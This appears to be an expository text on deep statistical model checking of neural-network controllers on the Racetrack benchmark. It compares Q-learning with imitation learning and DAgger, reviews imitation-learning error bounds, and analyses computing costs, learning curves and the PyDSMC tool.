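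Strategy sampling also gives a guarantee in only one direction. If a sampled policy reaches the goal with probability at least 0.6, the optimum is also at least 0.6, but it could be much higher because the search may have missed the best policies. D'Argenio and colleagues represent policies with 32-bit integers, which allows about 4.3 billion policies, fewer than the number possible with just eleven states and nine actions in each.

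If a sampled policy has a clearly higher goal probability than the network, the network can be improved, but failing to find such a policy does not show that the network is optimal. The network is also a policy, so its DSMC estimate gives another lower bound on the optimal goal probability. On Racetrack, a trained network's bound will usually be higher than the one from policies picked by a hash function.

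### When sampling a fixed policy makes sense

DSMC is the weaker method on tracks of the original size, where a computer can build the whole chain and compute the optimum. It is also weaker when crashes are very rare or when a proof must cover every starting state.

Deep statistical model checking becomes the only practical method when the policy can reach more states than fit in memory and a solver can't analyse the network, either because it is too large or because its weights are secret. The available abstraction results are for small networks, and the analyses often took hours, so abstraction seems unlikely to scale to networks with millions of weights.

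In such cases the optimum usually can't be computed either, so the analyst has to compare the network with other policies. Gros and colleagues wrote a simple controller by hand that brakes when a wall is near and otherwise accelerates towards the goal. It was moderately less likely to reach the goal than their best networks. If a controller like this did better than a network from some cell, some of the network's failures from that cell would be avoidable, but if it did worse, the network could still be far from the optimum.

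## Policies learned by reinforcement and by imitation

An analyst can compare a network with a handwritten controller or with networks trained by a different method. In a 2020 study separate from DSMC, Gros and colleagues trained some networks on Racetrack by reinforcement learning and others to imitate a shortest-path planner. The imitation-trained networks crashed far more often, even though they learned from optimal decisions.

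### Labels from a planner

The planner was a version of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, adapted to Racetrack. It explores states in order of the number of moves made so far plus an estimate of the number still needed. It finds an acceleration that begins one of the shortest routes to the goal from a given position and velocity. The search assumes that every acceleration takes effect, so a shortest route can end in a wall at the 10% noise level used in the study's noisy tests.

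The team built six data sets of about 100,000 labelled states each.

| Data set | States | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random positions and velocities | One optimal action |
| 2 | All states on shortest routes from the start line, starting at rest | One optimal action |
| 3 | All states on shortest routes from random positions, starting at rest | One optimal action |
| 4 | All states on shortest routes from random positions and velocities | One optimal action |
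| 5 | Random positions and velocities | All optimal actions |
| 6 | Random positions and velocities with only one optimal action | That action |

The sets differ because it is hard to know which states a network will need. Set 1 covers the whole state space evenly, including many states that no sensible driver would enter. Sets 2 and 3 contain the states that a perfect driver passes through, so a network trained on them learns little about recovering from a mistake. Sets 5 and 6 deal with ties between actions. On an open stretch, several accelerations may begin equally short routes, so two nearly identical states can have different labels in the first four sets. No set combines whole routes with all optimal actions, because the number of shortest routes grows exponentially with their length.

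### The learners

The simplest learners were two kinds of linear classifier, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, which score each action by a weighted sum of the 15 inputs. The other learners were networks of the size described earlier. Each passive imitation network trained on one of the six sets for up to 20 passes.

For active imitation learning, the team used DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It starts with a partly trained network and repeats four steps:

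1. The current network drives, and the program records the states it reaches.
2. The expert labels each of these states with the action to imitate.
3. The program adds the new pairs of state and action to the training set.
4. A new network trains on the enlarged set and does the driving in the next round.

In the original DAgger algorithm, the expert can choose some of the actions in step 1, which keeps a poor early network from reaching irrelevant states. Gros and colleagues let the network choose all of them. They began with networks trained on the six data sets and added 100,000 labels over 20 rounds, so DAgger used about twice as many labels as passive imitation.

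The deep Q-networks were trained without labels in four modes, using either the start line or random starts, with or without noise. At first, every action was random. After each drive, the share of random actions was multiplied by 0.999 until it reached a minimum of 1 in 10,000, which takes about 9,200 drives.

The team limited the reinforcement learning networks' memory of past moves to 100,000 entries to match the size of the imitation learning data sets. All the networks were the same size, but those trained by reinforcement probably learned from more data in total. The paper allows 100,000 training drives. The training curves in Gros's master's thesis stop at 10,000, but even that many drives of 15 moves each would give 150,000 moves.

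### Success rates

Each driver made 10,000 test drives in each of six settings, with a limit of 1,000 moves per drive. For every drive, all the drivers started in the same state. The track was most likely Barto-small, which Gros also used for the closest follow-up experiments. The paper shows the results only as charts, but the thesis gives the percentage of drives that reached the goal.

| Start | Noise | Q-network | DAgger | Passive network | Logistic regression | Linear discriminant |
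|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start line, at rest | No | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Start line, at rest | Yes | 99.27 | 64.24 | 47.61 | 51.22 | 40.16 |
| Random position, at rest | No | 100 | 92.37 | 57.10 | 49.51 | 24.32 |
| Random position, at rest | Yes | 99.28 | 76.67 | 47.79 | 46.04 | 22.86 |
| Random position and velocity | No | 65.05 | 60.04 | 42.95 | 38.02 | 16.02 |
| Random position and velocity | Yes | 60.09 | 44.96 | 33.81 | 31.47 | 15.62 |

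Nearly all the failures were crashes. In noisy runs from the start line, the Q-network reached the goal more than 1.5 times as often as the DAgger network. The DAgger network crashed 49 times as often as the Q-network in these runs.

These rates come from plain simulation rather than modes, and they lack its error bounds. But with 10,000 independent drives, each rate is accurate to about one percentage point at 95% confidence, so chance in the test drives cannot explain such large gaps. Each rate also averages over many starting states, so, like a learning curve, it could hide a region where an otherwise good driver always fails.

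The two settings with random velocities are hard to interpret because some cars start too fast to avoid a wall, and the team doesn't report how many. The Q-network's 65% without noise could therefore be close to the best possible result or well below it.

Logistic regression did slightly better than the passive network from the start line with noise, an exception to the paper's claim that the linear classifiers performed worst. The network's far greater capacity to represent the planner's decisions did not make it drive more safely in this setting.

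### Optimal, secure and fatal actions

Gros and colleagues also classified single actions as optimal if they begin a shortest route to the goal, fatal if a crash is unavoidable afterwards, and secure otherwise. These definitions make sense only without noise, so the team applied them to the three noise-free settings. The table gives the percentages of optimal, secure and fatal actions, in that order.

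| Driver | Start line, at rest | Random position, at rest | Random position and velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-network | 77.9 / 18.55 / 3.55 | 70.6 / 28.05 / 1.35 | 67.85 / 26.2 / 5.95 |
| DAgger | 92.6 / 2.1 / 5.3 | 84.9 / 9.25 / 5.85 | 84.95 / 6.95 / 8.1 |
| Passive network | 98.85 / 1.05 / 0.1 | 95.65 / 3.7 / 0.65 | 95.3 / 3.3 / 1.4 |

The passive network chose the optimal action most often and a fatal action least often, yet it crashed more than the other two. (The text of the thesis instead has the passive network choosing fatal actions very often. This contradicts the thesis's own chart, while the paper's description agrees with it.)

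In the start-line setting, the Q-network chose a fatal action, one that always ends in a crash, in 3.55% of cases. Yet without noise it reached the goal in every drive from the start line. Unless the two results belong to different Q-networks, many of the tested states must have been ones it never reached in its own drives. The paper doesn't explain how the team picked these states. They may have come from the planner's routes, in which case the table measures how well each driver has learned the fastest route, not how safely it drives on its own.

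The passive network's results support the same conclusion. If it chose a fatal action in 0.65% of its decisions, a drive with 15 decisions would end in a crash about 9% of the time. But it crashed in 43% of noise-free drives from random positions at rest, so it must have performed much worse in the states it reached itself than in the tested ones.

Gros and colleagues conclude that the Q-network and the DAgger network probably avoid states where they would likely make a fatal choice, even if those states lie on a faster route.

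### Why a shortest route is risky

A shortest route passes close to walls and leaves braking until the last possible move. This works only if every later decision is also optimal. A learned policy always makes some mistakes, and at high speed next to a wall, a small mistake causes a crash. This is how Gros and colleagues explain the crashes of the imitation networks. The Q-network left more room, and in successful drives it needed more moves than any other driver, including the linear classifiers.

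The number of moves is a slightly unfair measure because it leaves out drives that crashed. A poor driver starting at random positions succeeds mostly from positions near the goal, which lowers its average. This problem doesn't arise when drivers begin at the start line without noise, since they all reached the goal. In the paper's example drives for this setting, the Q-network's path was the furthest from the shortest one.

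Noise is a second reason why shortest routes are risky, as an invented example shows. Suppose a car has to brake successfully twice before a bend. On route A it starts braking two moves before the bend. On route B it starts three moves before the bend and reaches the goal one move later. At 10% noise, the probabilities of taking the bend safely are

- route A: 0.9² = 0.81
- route B: 0.9³ + 3 · 0.9² · 0.1 = 0.972.

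On a track with three such bends, the car would get through with probability 0.53 on the fast route and 0.92 on the slow one.

A planner that ignores noise finds two safe routes and always chooses A because it is one move shorter. A network that copied this planner perfectly would still crash at the bend in 19% of drives.

Whether a Q-network learns to choose a fast or a slow route depends on whether it trains with noise. Suppose route A reaches the goal on move 15, route B reaches it on move 16, and any crash happens on move 10. With the study's rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, the expected returns without noise are 86.9 for A and 86.0 for B. With noise, they are about 62 and 82. Training with noise therefore strongly favors the slow route, while training without it slightly favors the fast one.

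### Copying errors, noise and rewards

Comparing crash rates with and without noise helps separate the network's own mistakes from the effect of noise. Without noise, the planner's labels are correct, and a driver that followed them exactly would never crash from a random position at rest. The passive network crashed in 42.9% of these drives, so all of those crashes must come from errors in copying the planner. Noise raised its crash rate to only 52.2%. The DAgger network's crash rate rose from 7.6% to 23.3%, so most of its crashes with noise would not have happened without it.

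Those additional crashes may have occurred because the DAgger network faithfully copied the planner's risky routes, or because noise pushed it into states where it copied the planner badly. Running the planner itself with noise, and replanning after every move, would help to distinguish these causes. If the planner reached the goal in 65% of noisy runs from the start line, the DAgger network's 64% would mean that it copied the planner very well but that the planner itself drives poorly under noise. If the planner reached the goal in 95% of runs, the network would be a poor copy. The paper does not give this figure.

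The comparison is also uneven because some of the Q-networks were trained with noise, while all the labels were produced without accounting for it. In a follow-up on Barto-small, Gros trained a Q-network in each of the four modes and tested them all with noise. The table shows how often they reached the goal.

| Training mode | From the start line (%) | From random positions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start-line, with noise | 99.14 | 95.73 |
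| Random-start, with noise | 89.23 | 97.79 |
| Random-start, without noise | 81.69 | 88.69 |
| Start-line, without noise | 80.91 | 86.93 |

The Q-networks trained without noise are a fairer comparison for the imitation networks. From the start line, they reached the goal in about 81% of drives, compared with 99% for the best Q-network and 64% for DAgger. Training with noise therefore seems to explain about half of the gap between the best Q-network and DAgger. This estimate is rough because it rests on one network per mode, and chance strongly affects Q-learning. In six noise-free training runs that differed only in random seed, the car first reached the goal after anywhere from 825 to 3,282 drives.

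The other half of the gap is probably related to the difference between labels and rewards. A label marks the planner's action as right and all others as wrong, so wasting one move is treated the same as hitting a wall. Q-values distinguish these mistakes. In the example without noise, choosing route B loses less than one point, while driving into the wall loses well over 100. A network too small to get everything right will do better if its training concentrates on the mistakes that lose the most points.

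Gros and colleagues acknowledge that the planner and the Q-networks had somewhat different objectives, although both favoured reaching the goal quickly. They tried to bring the objectives closer by penalizing every move during Q-learning, but training then worked badly.

The Q-network's cautious driving is partly a result of the chosen rewards. Gros varied the crash penalty between 0 and 100 points and trained six networks for each value. Milder penalties produced faster and riskier drivers, and with no penalty the networks had trouble learning to avoid walls. (In the thesis, Gros writes penalties as negative numbers, so −20 is "higher" than −50, and a "higher" penalty makes policies riskier.) A different penalty could therefore have produced a Q-network that drove more like the imitation networks.

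The team selected the best network of each type from 120 passive networks, 120 DAgger networks and eight Q-networks. The best of a larger pool scores higher on average, so this selection favoured imitation, but the Q-network still won. The results do not show how a typical network of any type performs.

The study gives good evidence that, with these labels and rewards, Q-learning produced a much safer policy than imitation. Gros and colleagues expect the result to carry over to other applications, particularly more complex control of autonomous vehicles. That is less certain, because much of the imitation policy's danger came from an expert that optimized only for speed and did not account for noise. A human driving instructor brakes early, so a network that imitated the instructor would learn from safer examples.

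### How errors compound

Passive imitation also has a weakness that doesn't depend on the expert's style, which is that one mistake makes the next more likely. Ross and Bagnell had put a bound on this effect before they developed DAgger with Gordon. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of policy π. If the learned policy π differs from the expert π* with probability ε on the states that the expert visits, then

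J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The learner makes its first mistake at any given step with probability at most about ε. It may then fail to recover and incur the full penalty at each remaining step, which adds at most T. Summing over all T steps gives T²ε, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the possible extra penalty. With an error rate ε of 1%, this is 4 for a task of 20 steps and 16 for a task of 40 steps.

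Ross and colleagues cite an example of this growth in which a program predicts a sequence, using each output to predict the next. If the program errs 1% of the time when the previous output is correct, we would expect 0.2 mistakes in 20 outputs if it were always given the correct previous output. When it relies on its own outputs, it makes about 1.9.

A Racetrack drive can crash at most once. If a crash counts as 1 and everything else as 0, the first mistake can add at most 1, and the bound becomes Tε. The passive network chose a non-optimal action in 4.35% of the tested states for random positions at rest. For a drive of 15 moves, the bound is 15 · 0.0435 = 0.65. The observed crash rate without noise was 0.43, which is consistent with the bound, assuming that the tested states came from the planner's routes.

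DAgger has a different bound:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + O(1).

Here ε is the error of the best available policy on the states collected during training, most of which the learner visited itself. The number u is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards, and O(1) is a term that doesn't grow with T. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T.

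Racetrack does not satisfy this condition, because not even the planner can save a car after a fatal action. When a crash costs 1, u is also 1, its highest possible value, so recovery by the expert gives DAgger no advantage in the bound. DAgger still did much better than passive imitation in the experiment, probably because its labels covered the states where the network needed them.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for machines such as robots, points out that DAgger's bounds assume the learner can reach a low error on the visited states and don't guarantee good performance from a finite amount of data.

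### When a fixed data set is enough

For years, the T² bound was the standard argument for active imitation learning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that passive imitation can do much better than this bound suggests. They considered a learner that maximizes the probability it assigns to the expert's actions, which is called training with logarithmic loss. If the expert always picks the same action in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

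8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here n is the number of complete expert drives in the data, R is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can represent. The length of the task does not appear in the formula.

The proof compares whole drives instead of single decisions. Suppose the expert and the learner start in the same state and experience the same random events. They follow the same path until they first disagree, so the probability that they disagree at some point is the same whether the expert or the learner is driving. An error measured on the expert's drives therefore also applies to the learner's drives, without an extra factor for length. A drive with a disagreement can lose at most R.

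Foster and colleagues also proved that no active method, including DAgger, can improve on this result for every set of policies. DAgger's clear win in the Racetrack experiment does not contradict this theorem, because the experiment does not meet the theorem's conditions.

The data would have to consist of complete expert drives under the same conditions as the test. Only three of the six data sets contain complete drives, and all three are free of noise. The network would also have to be able to reproduce every decision of the expert planner, and nobody knows whether 5,769 parameters are enough for that. If they aren't, some error will remain, and *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) notes that neither a better method nor more computation can remove it.

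The Racetrack networks were also trained with squared error instead of logarithmic loss, which probably made little difference. Foster and colleagues got similar results with both losses on a simple driving game in which the car always moves one cell forward and can only change lanes to avoid obstacles. The imitating policies improved when trained on more expert drives and did slightly worse on longer tracks, apparently because the expert's policy was more complicated there. The game has no inertia or noise, so it doesn't test the dangers that matter most on Racetrack.

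The formula is also far too loose to predict how a particular network will perform. If each of the 5,769 parameters is a 32-bit number, ln|Π| is about 128,000. Under the formula, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 when R is 1 would then require more than 10 million expert drives. A data set of 100,000 states contains fewer than 10,000 drives if each takes more than ten moves.

Active learning can still help for other reasons. Foster and colleagues construct a problem in which the expert's first action is very hard to predict but any mistake is easy to correct on the next step. DAgger learns the correction from a few episodes, while a passive learner needs a lot of data to learn the first action. In another of their problems, the expert also reveals how much worse each alternative would be, and an active learner can use this information to avoid serious mistakes. The planner's labels on Racetrack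 did not allow this.

Later work has found more situations in which passive imitation fails. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert that sometimes picks a wrong action by accident. If this happens with probability η, the number of T-step drives that a passive learner needs to match the expert's intended policy grows roughly like (1 − η)^(−T). At η = 0.1, this factor is about 8 for 20 steps and 68 for 40 steps. With active learning, the number of drives grows much more slowly.

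On Racetrack, the noise affected the car and not the expert planner's choices, so this result does not explain the crashes there. The planner's labels contained no accidental errors, but they were consistently too risky for a slippery road, and more labels from the same planner would not correct that.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can also grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions are continuous. Racetrack has only nine actions, but a real car has a continuous steering angle. This is another reason for caution in applying Racetrack results, whether for or against imitation, to real vehicles.

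### Labels that take noise into account

A model checker can produce labels that account for noise. It labels each state with the action that attains the maximum in the equation for Vmax from the previous section. In the braking example, this label would favour route B. The rule also needs a way to break ties, because standing still can count as optimal for a car at rest, and a network that copied this choice might never move.

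Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues (2023), in *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS*, solved this problem in a different game, Frozen Lake, where a robot crosses a slippery grid with holes and sometimes slides sideways. Their expert uses the policy that takes the fewest steps on average among those with the highest probability of success. The model checker Storm computed this policy, and a network learned from 760,000 labelled states. The labels gave a score for every action, so the network could also learn which mistakes were serious.

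On 1,000 random maps, the expert, Storm's policy, reached the target in 93% of games and the network imitating it in 81%. A repeat of the experiment used a weaker expert, based on a search method that estimates the value of actions from random simulations. This expert won 77% of games and its imitator 69%. The better expert produced the better imitator, which also won more games than the weaker expert.

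These results suggest that imitation can work reasonably well in a noisy environment if the labels take the noise into account. They don't show how much the noise-aware labels contributed, because the study had no network trained on shortest paths for comparison. The task also differs from Racetrack. The robot has no inertia, so it never has to brake several moves ahead. But its network had to work on new maps, whereas each Racetrack network is used on only one.

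The same study provides stronger evidence about the choice of states. In the video game Pac-Man, Chakraborty and colleagues used a variant of DAgger that adds a visited state only if the network's scores there are clearly wrong. After five rounds, the network won 64% of games, while a network trained on the same number of randomly generated states won 15%. Both networks learned from the same expert, which won 87%, so the difference came from the states in the training set. DAgger also outperformed passive imitation on Racetrack.

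A direct test on Racetrack would be to train passive and DAgger networks on both shortest-path and noise-aware labels, and compare each network with the expert it copied. Barto-small is small enough for a model checker to label every state. DSMC could then estimate the crash probability from each starting cell, which would show whether noise-aware labels make the networks safer at the bends or only raise the average.

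## Computing cost on larger tracks and with better-trained networks

DSMC analyses every starting cell separately, so the computing time for a full probability map is

number of starting cells × runs per cell × time per run.

The number of cells depends only on the track. The number of runs depends on the error bound and on how often the policy succeeds. The time per run depends mainly on the number of moves, because each move requires a network call and a collision check. For example, 550 cells with 2,000 runs each and 40 moves per run require 44 million moves, which take about 12 hours on one processor core at one millisecond per move.

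Gros and colleagues studied how the amount of computing needed changes with track size and network quality. Their study took 158,377 processing hours, probably summed over processor cores, since the team used five virtual machines with eight virtual cores each. On all 40 cores, this amounts to about five and a half months of continuous computing.

### Barto-big with smaller cells

To make the track larger without changing its shape, the team divided each cell of Barto-big into N by N smaller cells.

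| N | Grid | Cells, including walls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 × 33 | 990 |
| 2 | 60 × 66 | 3,960 |
| 3 | 90 × 99 | 8,910 |
| 4 | 120 × 132 | 15,840 |
| 5 | 150 × 165 | 24,750 |

The models had millions of states even at the smaller sizes and almost 150 million at N = 5. This is far more than the 437,000 states estimated earlier for the original track, probably because the JANI model also has intermediate states for the collision checks. According to Klauck, the team lowered the noise level to 10% to make the largest tracks easier. They trained five networks for each N and estimated the goal probability from every cell, with the usual error bound of 0.01.

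For well-trained networks, the average time per cell grew linearly with N. The number of runs per cell hardly grew and varied more between networks than between track sizes.

Gros and colleagues attribute the linear growth to longer runs. The number of moves may not fully explain it, because a car can reach higher speeds on a longer track. Under constant acceleration, distance grows with the square of time, so an ideal driver needs only about √5, or 2.2, times as many moves on a track five times as long. But the collision automaton checks every cell along the path, so the work of checking for collisions still grows in proportion to N.

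The time for the whole map grew much faster than the time per cell, since the number of starting cells grows with N². If the time per cell is proportional to N, the total is proportional to N³, so it is 125 times as long at N = 5 as at N = 1. Judging by the scales of Klauck's charts, checking the well-trained networks took up to about 140 seconds per cell and 500 hours per map.

An analyst could avoid much of this work by checking only some of the cells. At N = 5, 25 small cells cover the same piece of road as one original cell, and their goal probabilities will often be similar. Checking one cell from each group would give a map as detailed as the original and would take about five times as much computation.

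The linear trend is approximate because the networks for different track sizes were not equally good everywhere. When the team compared N = 2 with N = 5 cell by cell, the differences in time were very mixed and were largest where one of the two networks drove poorly. It is also hard to match networks across sizes by training return, because discounting lowers the return of the longer drives on larger tracks. Klauck mentions that the team also used DSMC to check that the networks were of similar quality.

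Even the largest model may be small enough for exhaustive computation. Storing one eight-byte number for each of 150 million states takes 1.2 gigabytes, although storing the transitions would take several times more. The study measures how the cost of DSMC grows, but it doesn't test a model so large that DSMC is clearly the only option.

### Why half-trained networks cost the most

The team also measured the cost at different stages of training, using networks saved every 5,000 episodes, up to 25,000 episodes for N = 1 and 45,000 for N = 2. The average time per cell rose and then fell, and the same easy-hard-easy pattern appeared at the other track sizes.

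The cause is the variance of a single run's outcome, p(1 − p), which is highest when the goal probability p is 0.5. The next table shows this effect under the adaptive stopping rule for three invented networks.

| Network | Goal probability | p(1 − p) | Runs | Moves per run | Total moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely trained | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1,910 | 8 | 15,000 |
| Half-trained | 0.5 | 0.25 | 18,440 | 25 | 461,000 |
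| Well trained | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1,910 | 40 | 76,000 |

The barely trained and well-trained networks need the same number of runs, but checking the well-trained one takes five times as many moves because a complete drive is longer than an early crash. In the measurements, networks that achieved only 20% of the best training return also took much less time to check than well-trained ones, at most about 15 seconds per cell on Klauck's chart.

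Networks with a medium return should then have needed the most computation, but they needed roughly as much as the well-trained ones, with more variation. Gros and colleagues conclude that the hard phase is short and only loosely related to the return. This makes sense because the return is an average over the whole track, while the number of runs depends on the goal probability in each cell. A network with a goal probability of 0.5 everywhere needs about 18,440 runs per cell. A network that always succeeds from half the cells and always fails from the rest has the same average goal probability but needs only about 490 runs per cell.

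The team also compared a good and a bad network cell by cell at N = 3. Both had trained for the same number of episodes, but with different settings. Near the start line, the bad network usually crashed quickly, so it took less time to check than the good one. In the first bend, the bad network sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and checking it took much longer than checking the good one, in places more than ten times as long. This difference shrank closer to the goal, except in the last bend, where the bad network often failed.

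In some cells near the goal, the bad network almost never succeeded, yet took longer to check than the good one. Klauck explains that the good network was very quick to check there, and that measurements of such short times are easily disturbed.

The easy-hard-easy pattern depends on a stopping rule that adapts to the results. With the method that Budde and colleagues recommend, every cell would get 9,701 runs, and the amount of computation would depend only on the length of the runs. The half-trained network in the table would need about half as many runs as under the adaptive rule, and the well-trained one about five times as many.

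### A network and a handwritten controller

Gros and colleagues also mapped the number of runs that modes needed in each cell. The boundaries between colour bands double from 512 runs up to 16,384. The top band, for 16,384 runs or more, is further evidence that modes used the adaptive rule, since the Chow–Robbins rule would never need that many.

Under the adaptive rule, every run from a cell in the lowest band had the same outcome, and a cell in the top band has a goal probability between about 0.33 and 0.67. A run-count map therefore shows where the outcome is uncertain, but not whether a reliable outcome is success or failure.

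The team used these maps to compare their networks with the handwritten controller they had built into the JANI model. The controller heads for the nearest goal cell and accelerates only if the car could still stop before hitting a wall. It brakes if the current speed would lead to a crash. When a wall blocks the direct route, the car eventually stops in front of it, then drives along the wall until it can head for the goal again.

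Checking this controller took more runs than checking the networks because its outcomes varied more. It was clearly less likely than the networks to reach the goal from positions near the start of Ring and in the first half of Barto-big. Its rule for a safe speed seems to assume that the brakes always work. The rule would allow the earlier example of speed 5 with ten free cells ahead, which usually ends in a crash at 20% noise. The controller also drives very close to walls, while the networks had learned to keep some distance.

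This comparison shows that a network does not necessarily take more computation to check than a conventional program. Gros and colleagues warn against reading too much into it, because it involves only one controller. A more cautious handwritten controller might well have needed fewer runs than the networks.

### Network calls and long runs

Each call to the network took 1 to 4 milliseconds, and building the network at the start of an analysis took at most 6. Gros and colleagues describe the overhead of the calls as negligible, which is hard to reconcile with the number of calls. A cell with 2,000 runs of 40 moves needs 80,000 calls. Even at 1 millisecond each, these take 80 seconds on one core or 10 seconds on eight. The average times per cell for N = 1 and N = 2 were at most about 35 seconds, so the calls could account for a large part of them.

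A modern processor should need only microseconds for the roughly 5,600 multiplications in a call, so most of the measured time is probably software overhead, or the timer was too coarse to measure such short calls. A more efficient implementation might make the calls much faster.

Cars that idle can also increase computing time. If modes does not detect that a car is stuck, the run continues to the limit of 10,000 steps. If 5% of the runs from a cell do this and the others take 40 moves, the average length rises to 538 moves, and the analysis takes about 13 times as long. Lowering the limit to 1,000 steps would reduce the average to 88 moves, and few useful drives on the original tracks are likely to take that long.

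In the PyDSMC experiments by Gros and colleagues, checking a network on an extended version of Racetrack took about 2 minutes for up to 23,000 runs, which averaged 32 steps. The video game Breakout took 10 hours and 38 minutes for only 10,000 runs, because they averaged about 26,500 steps. Both analyses processed roughly 6,000 to 7,000 steps per second, so the total number of steps explains nearly all the difference in time.

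Much of the time on Breakout may have gone into idling. The network lost its first life after 259 steps on average, so at that rate a game with five lives would last about 1,300 steps.

### Larger networks and parallel hardware

The scaling study used one track shape and small, fully connected networks. The networks always received the car's exact position and speed, and none had to process images. Gros and colleagues say the effect of more complex networks on computing cost still needs testing, especially for the convolutional networks that process images. They also leave problems with incomplete information to future work.

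Giving the network limited information does not necessarily make the analysis require more computation. In the extended Racetrack of the PyDSMC experiments, the network received information only about the car's surroundings. The simulator still had the complete state, so it could calculate each next step as usual.

A larger network doesn't need more runs if its drives have the same outcomes as a smaller network's, but each call to it takes longer. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a simulation where simple agents move around a grid until enough of their neighbours are similar to them. In one version, a language model classified the neighbours of a single agent. The statistical model checker needed 20 simulations with or without the language model, but the total time rose from about 2 seconds to 8,917 seconds. The language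 model made 61 decisions per simulation, at about 7.3 seconds each.

At that speed, the 80,000 calls for one Racetrack cell would take almost a week, and a map of 550 cells would take more than ten years. Most networks that control machines are much faster, but even at 50 milliseconds per call, each cell would take more than an hour without parallel hardware.

Parallel hardware can help because the runs and the starting cells are independent. The 500-hour map would take about 5 hours on 100 machines like the original one. Graphics processors can also evaluate a network for many states at once. PyDSMC uses this to advance several simulations together, and Gros and colleagues found that this made the analysis much faster. In the published DSMC design, modes calls the network for one action at a time, so it would have to group calls from different runs to get the same benefit.

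More hardware does not reduce the total computation. If the computation for a full map grows with N³, doubling N requires eight times as many machines to finish in the same time. The moves within a run must also happen in order, because each decision depends on the state the previous move produced. At 7.3 seconds per call, a drive of 40 moves would take nearly five minutes even if every run had its own machine.

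## Using the estimates to choose and retrain policies

Training produces many versions of a network, and engineers usually keep the one at the highest point of the learning curve. On Barto-big, they would have kept a network that seldom reached the goal from one area near the start. Engineers can instead use DSMC estimates to choose a version, and to focus further training on the places where a network drives badly.

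### Training curves and measured returns

Gros and colleagues tested learning curves as part of their work on PyDSMC, the Python tool that runs DSMC in ordinary simulators. They trained networks on Racetrack, MinigridSafe (a grid-navigation task) and Half Cheetah (a simulated running robot). After every learning step, they measured the current network's mean return in separate runs not used for training. They compared these measurements with the curves researchers commonly publish, which show either a single training run or the average of several.

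Most of the time, the learning curve lay outside the 95% confidence interval of the measured return. On Racetrack and MinigridSafe, the curve of a single training run also peaked at a different time from the measured return. The network at the curve's peak was substantially worse than the best network from the same run. Gros and colleagues show these results in graphs and do not give a figure for the difference.

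They name three causes:

- **Exploration.** During training, the program sometimes tries random actions. If it does so in 5% of moves, 87% of drives with 40 moves contain at least one random action, and a single one can cause a crash next to a wall. The finished network drives without them.
- **Few samples.** Each point on the curve averages a limited number of drives, so chance moves it up and down.
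- **A changing policy.** The network keeps learning while the program collects the drives for one point. If the return rises by 1 point every 100 drives, the mean of the last 500 drives is about 2.5 points behind the current network.

Small samples are especially misleading when someone picks the network with the highest estimate. Suppose 100 saved networks all have a goal probability of 0.9. With 100 drives each, the best-looking one will appear to reach the goal about 97% of the time, although it is no better than the others. With 1,000 drives each, the figure will still be about 92%. The same effect probably exaggerates the gap that Gros and colleagues found. A reliable estimate for the selected network requires fresh runs, as it does for the worst cell on a probability map.

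Gros and colleagues looked specifically for cases where the learning curve was adequate and found a few. In some, the curve nearly matched the measured return, and in others the network at the curve's peak was about as good as the best one. They call such cases rare, but three tasks are too few to show how common they are. Their stronger argument is that engineers cannot tell whether a curve is adequate without measuring the networks' performance.

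Gros and colleagues acknowledge that measuring after every learning step often takes too much computation, and their PyDSMC documentation recommends measuring periodically instead. Engineers can reduce the computation further by checking every saved network roughly and then only the best ones precisely. By Okamoto's bound, estimating a goal probability to within 0.05 takes 738 runs, compared with 18,445 to within 0.01. Checking 20 networks to within 0.05 and then the best three to within 0.01 takes about 70,000 runs, while checking all 20 to within 0.01 takes about 369,000.

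Even with accurate estimates, engineers must choose which quantity to compare. An accurate average over all cells would still have favoured the Barto-big network that did badly near the start. Engineers should compare goal probabilities on the start line if every real drive begins there, but could compare the worst cells if a car may start anywhere.

### Checking networks without a formal model

Unlike MoGym, PyDSMC doesn't require a JANI model. It needs only a simulator with the Gymnasium interface, so it can also check networks that play video games or control simulated robots. Gros and colleagues demonstrated it on eight tasks, including four with simulated robots.

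Gros and colleagues measured several properties of each network, which helped to explain its return. In one grid task with moving obstacles, a network had a mean discounted return of only 0.14. It reached the goal in 49% of runs, its estimated collision probability was 0, and its runs lasted 112 steps on average. Gros and colleagues concluded that it often stood still until time ran out. The reward formula and the mean undiscounted return of 0.25 imply that a successful run took about 78 steps. If all the other runs lasted the full 144 steps, the average would be 112, which matches the measured value and supports their conclusion.

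The main drawback of working without a formal model is that users cannot compute how well an optimal policy would perform. Value iteration needs the probability of every possible next state, but a Gymnasium simulator supplies only one randomly chosen next state at a time. PyDSMC can therefore show that a network reaches the goal in 49% of runs, but not whether the best possible policy would reach it in 60% or 100%. Drawing a probability map also requires a simulator that lets the user set the starting state, which the simulator otherwise chooses.

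The sound interval methods for returns also require the user to supply the lowest and highest possible return. If the true range is wider than stated, the guarantee fails. This may have happened in the PyDSMC experiments on ProcGrid Traffic Gym, the version of Racetrack with other cars and random maps. Gros and colleagues list bounds of −100 and 150 for the undiscounted return but report a mean of 208.79. Even the mean discounted return, 170.49, is above the upper bound.

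The upper bound should be 250, because a car earns 150 points at the goal line and up to 100 more for passing the intermediate targets. The reported mean is consistent with this bound. If 84% of drives earn 250 points and 8% lose 100 in a crash, the average is 202 before counting the points that unsuccessful drives earn on the way.

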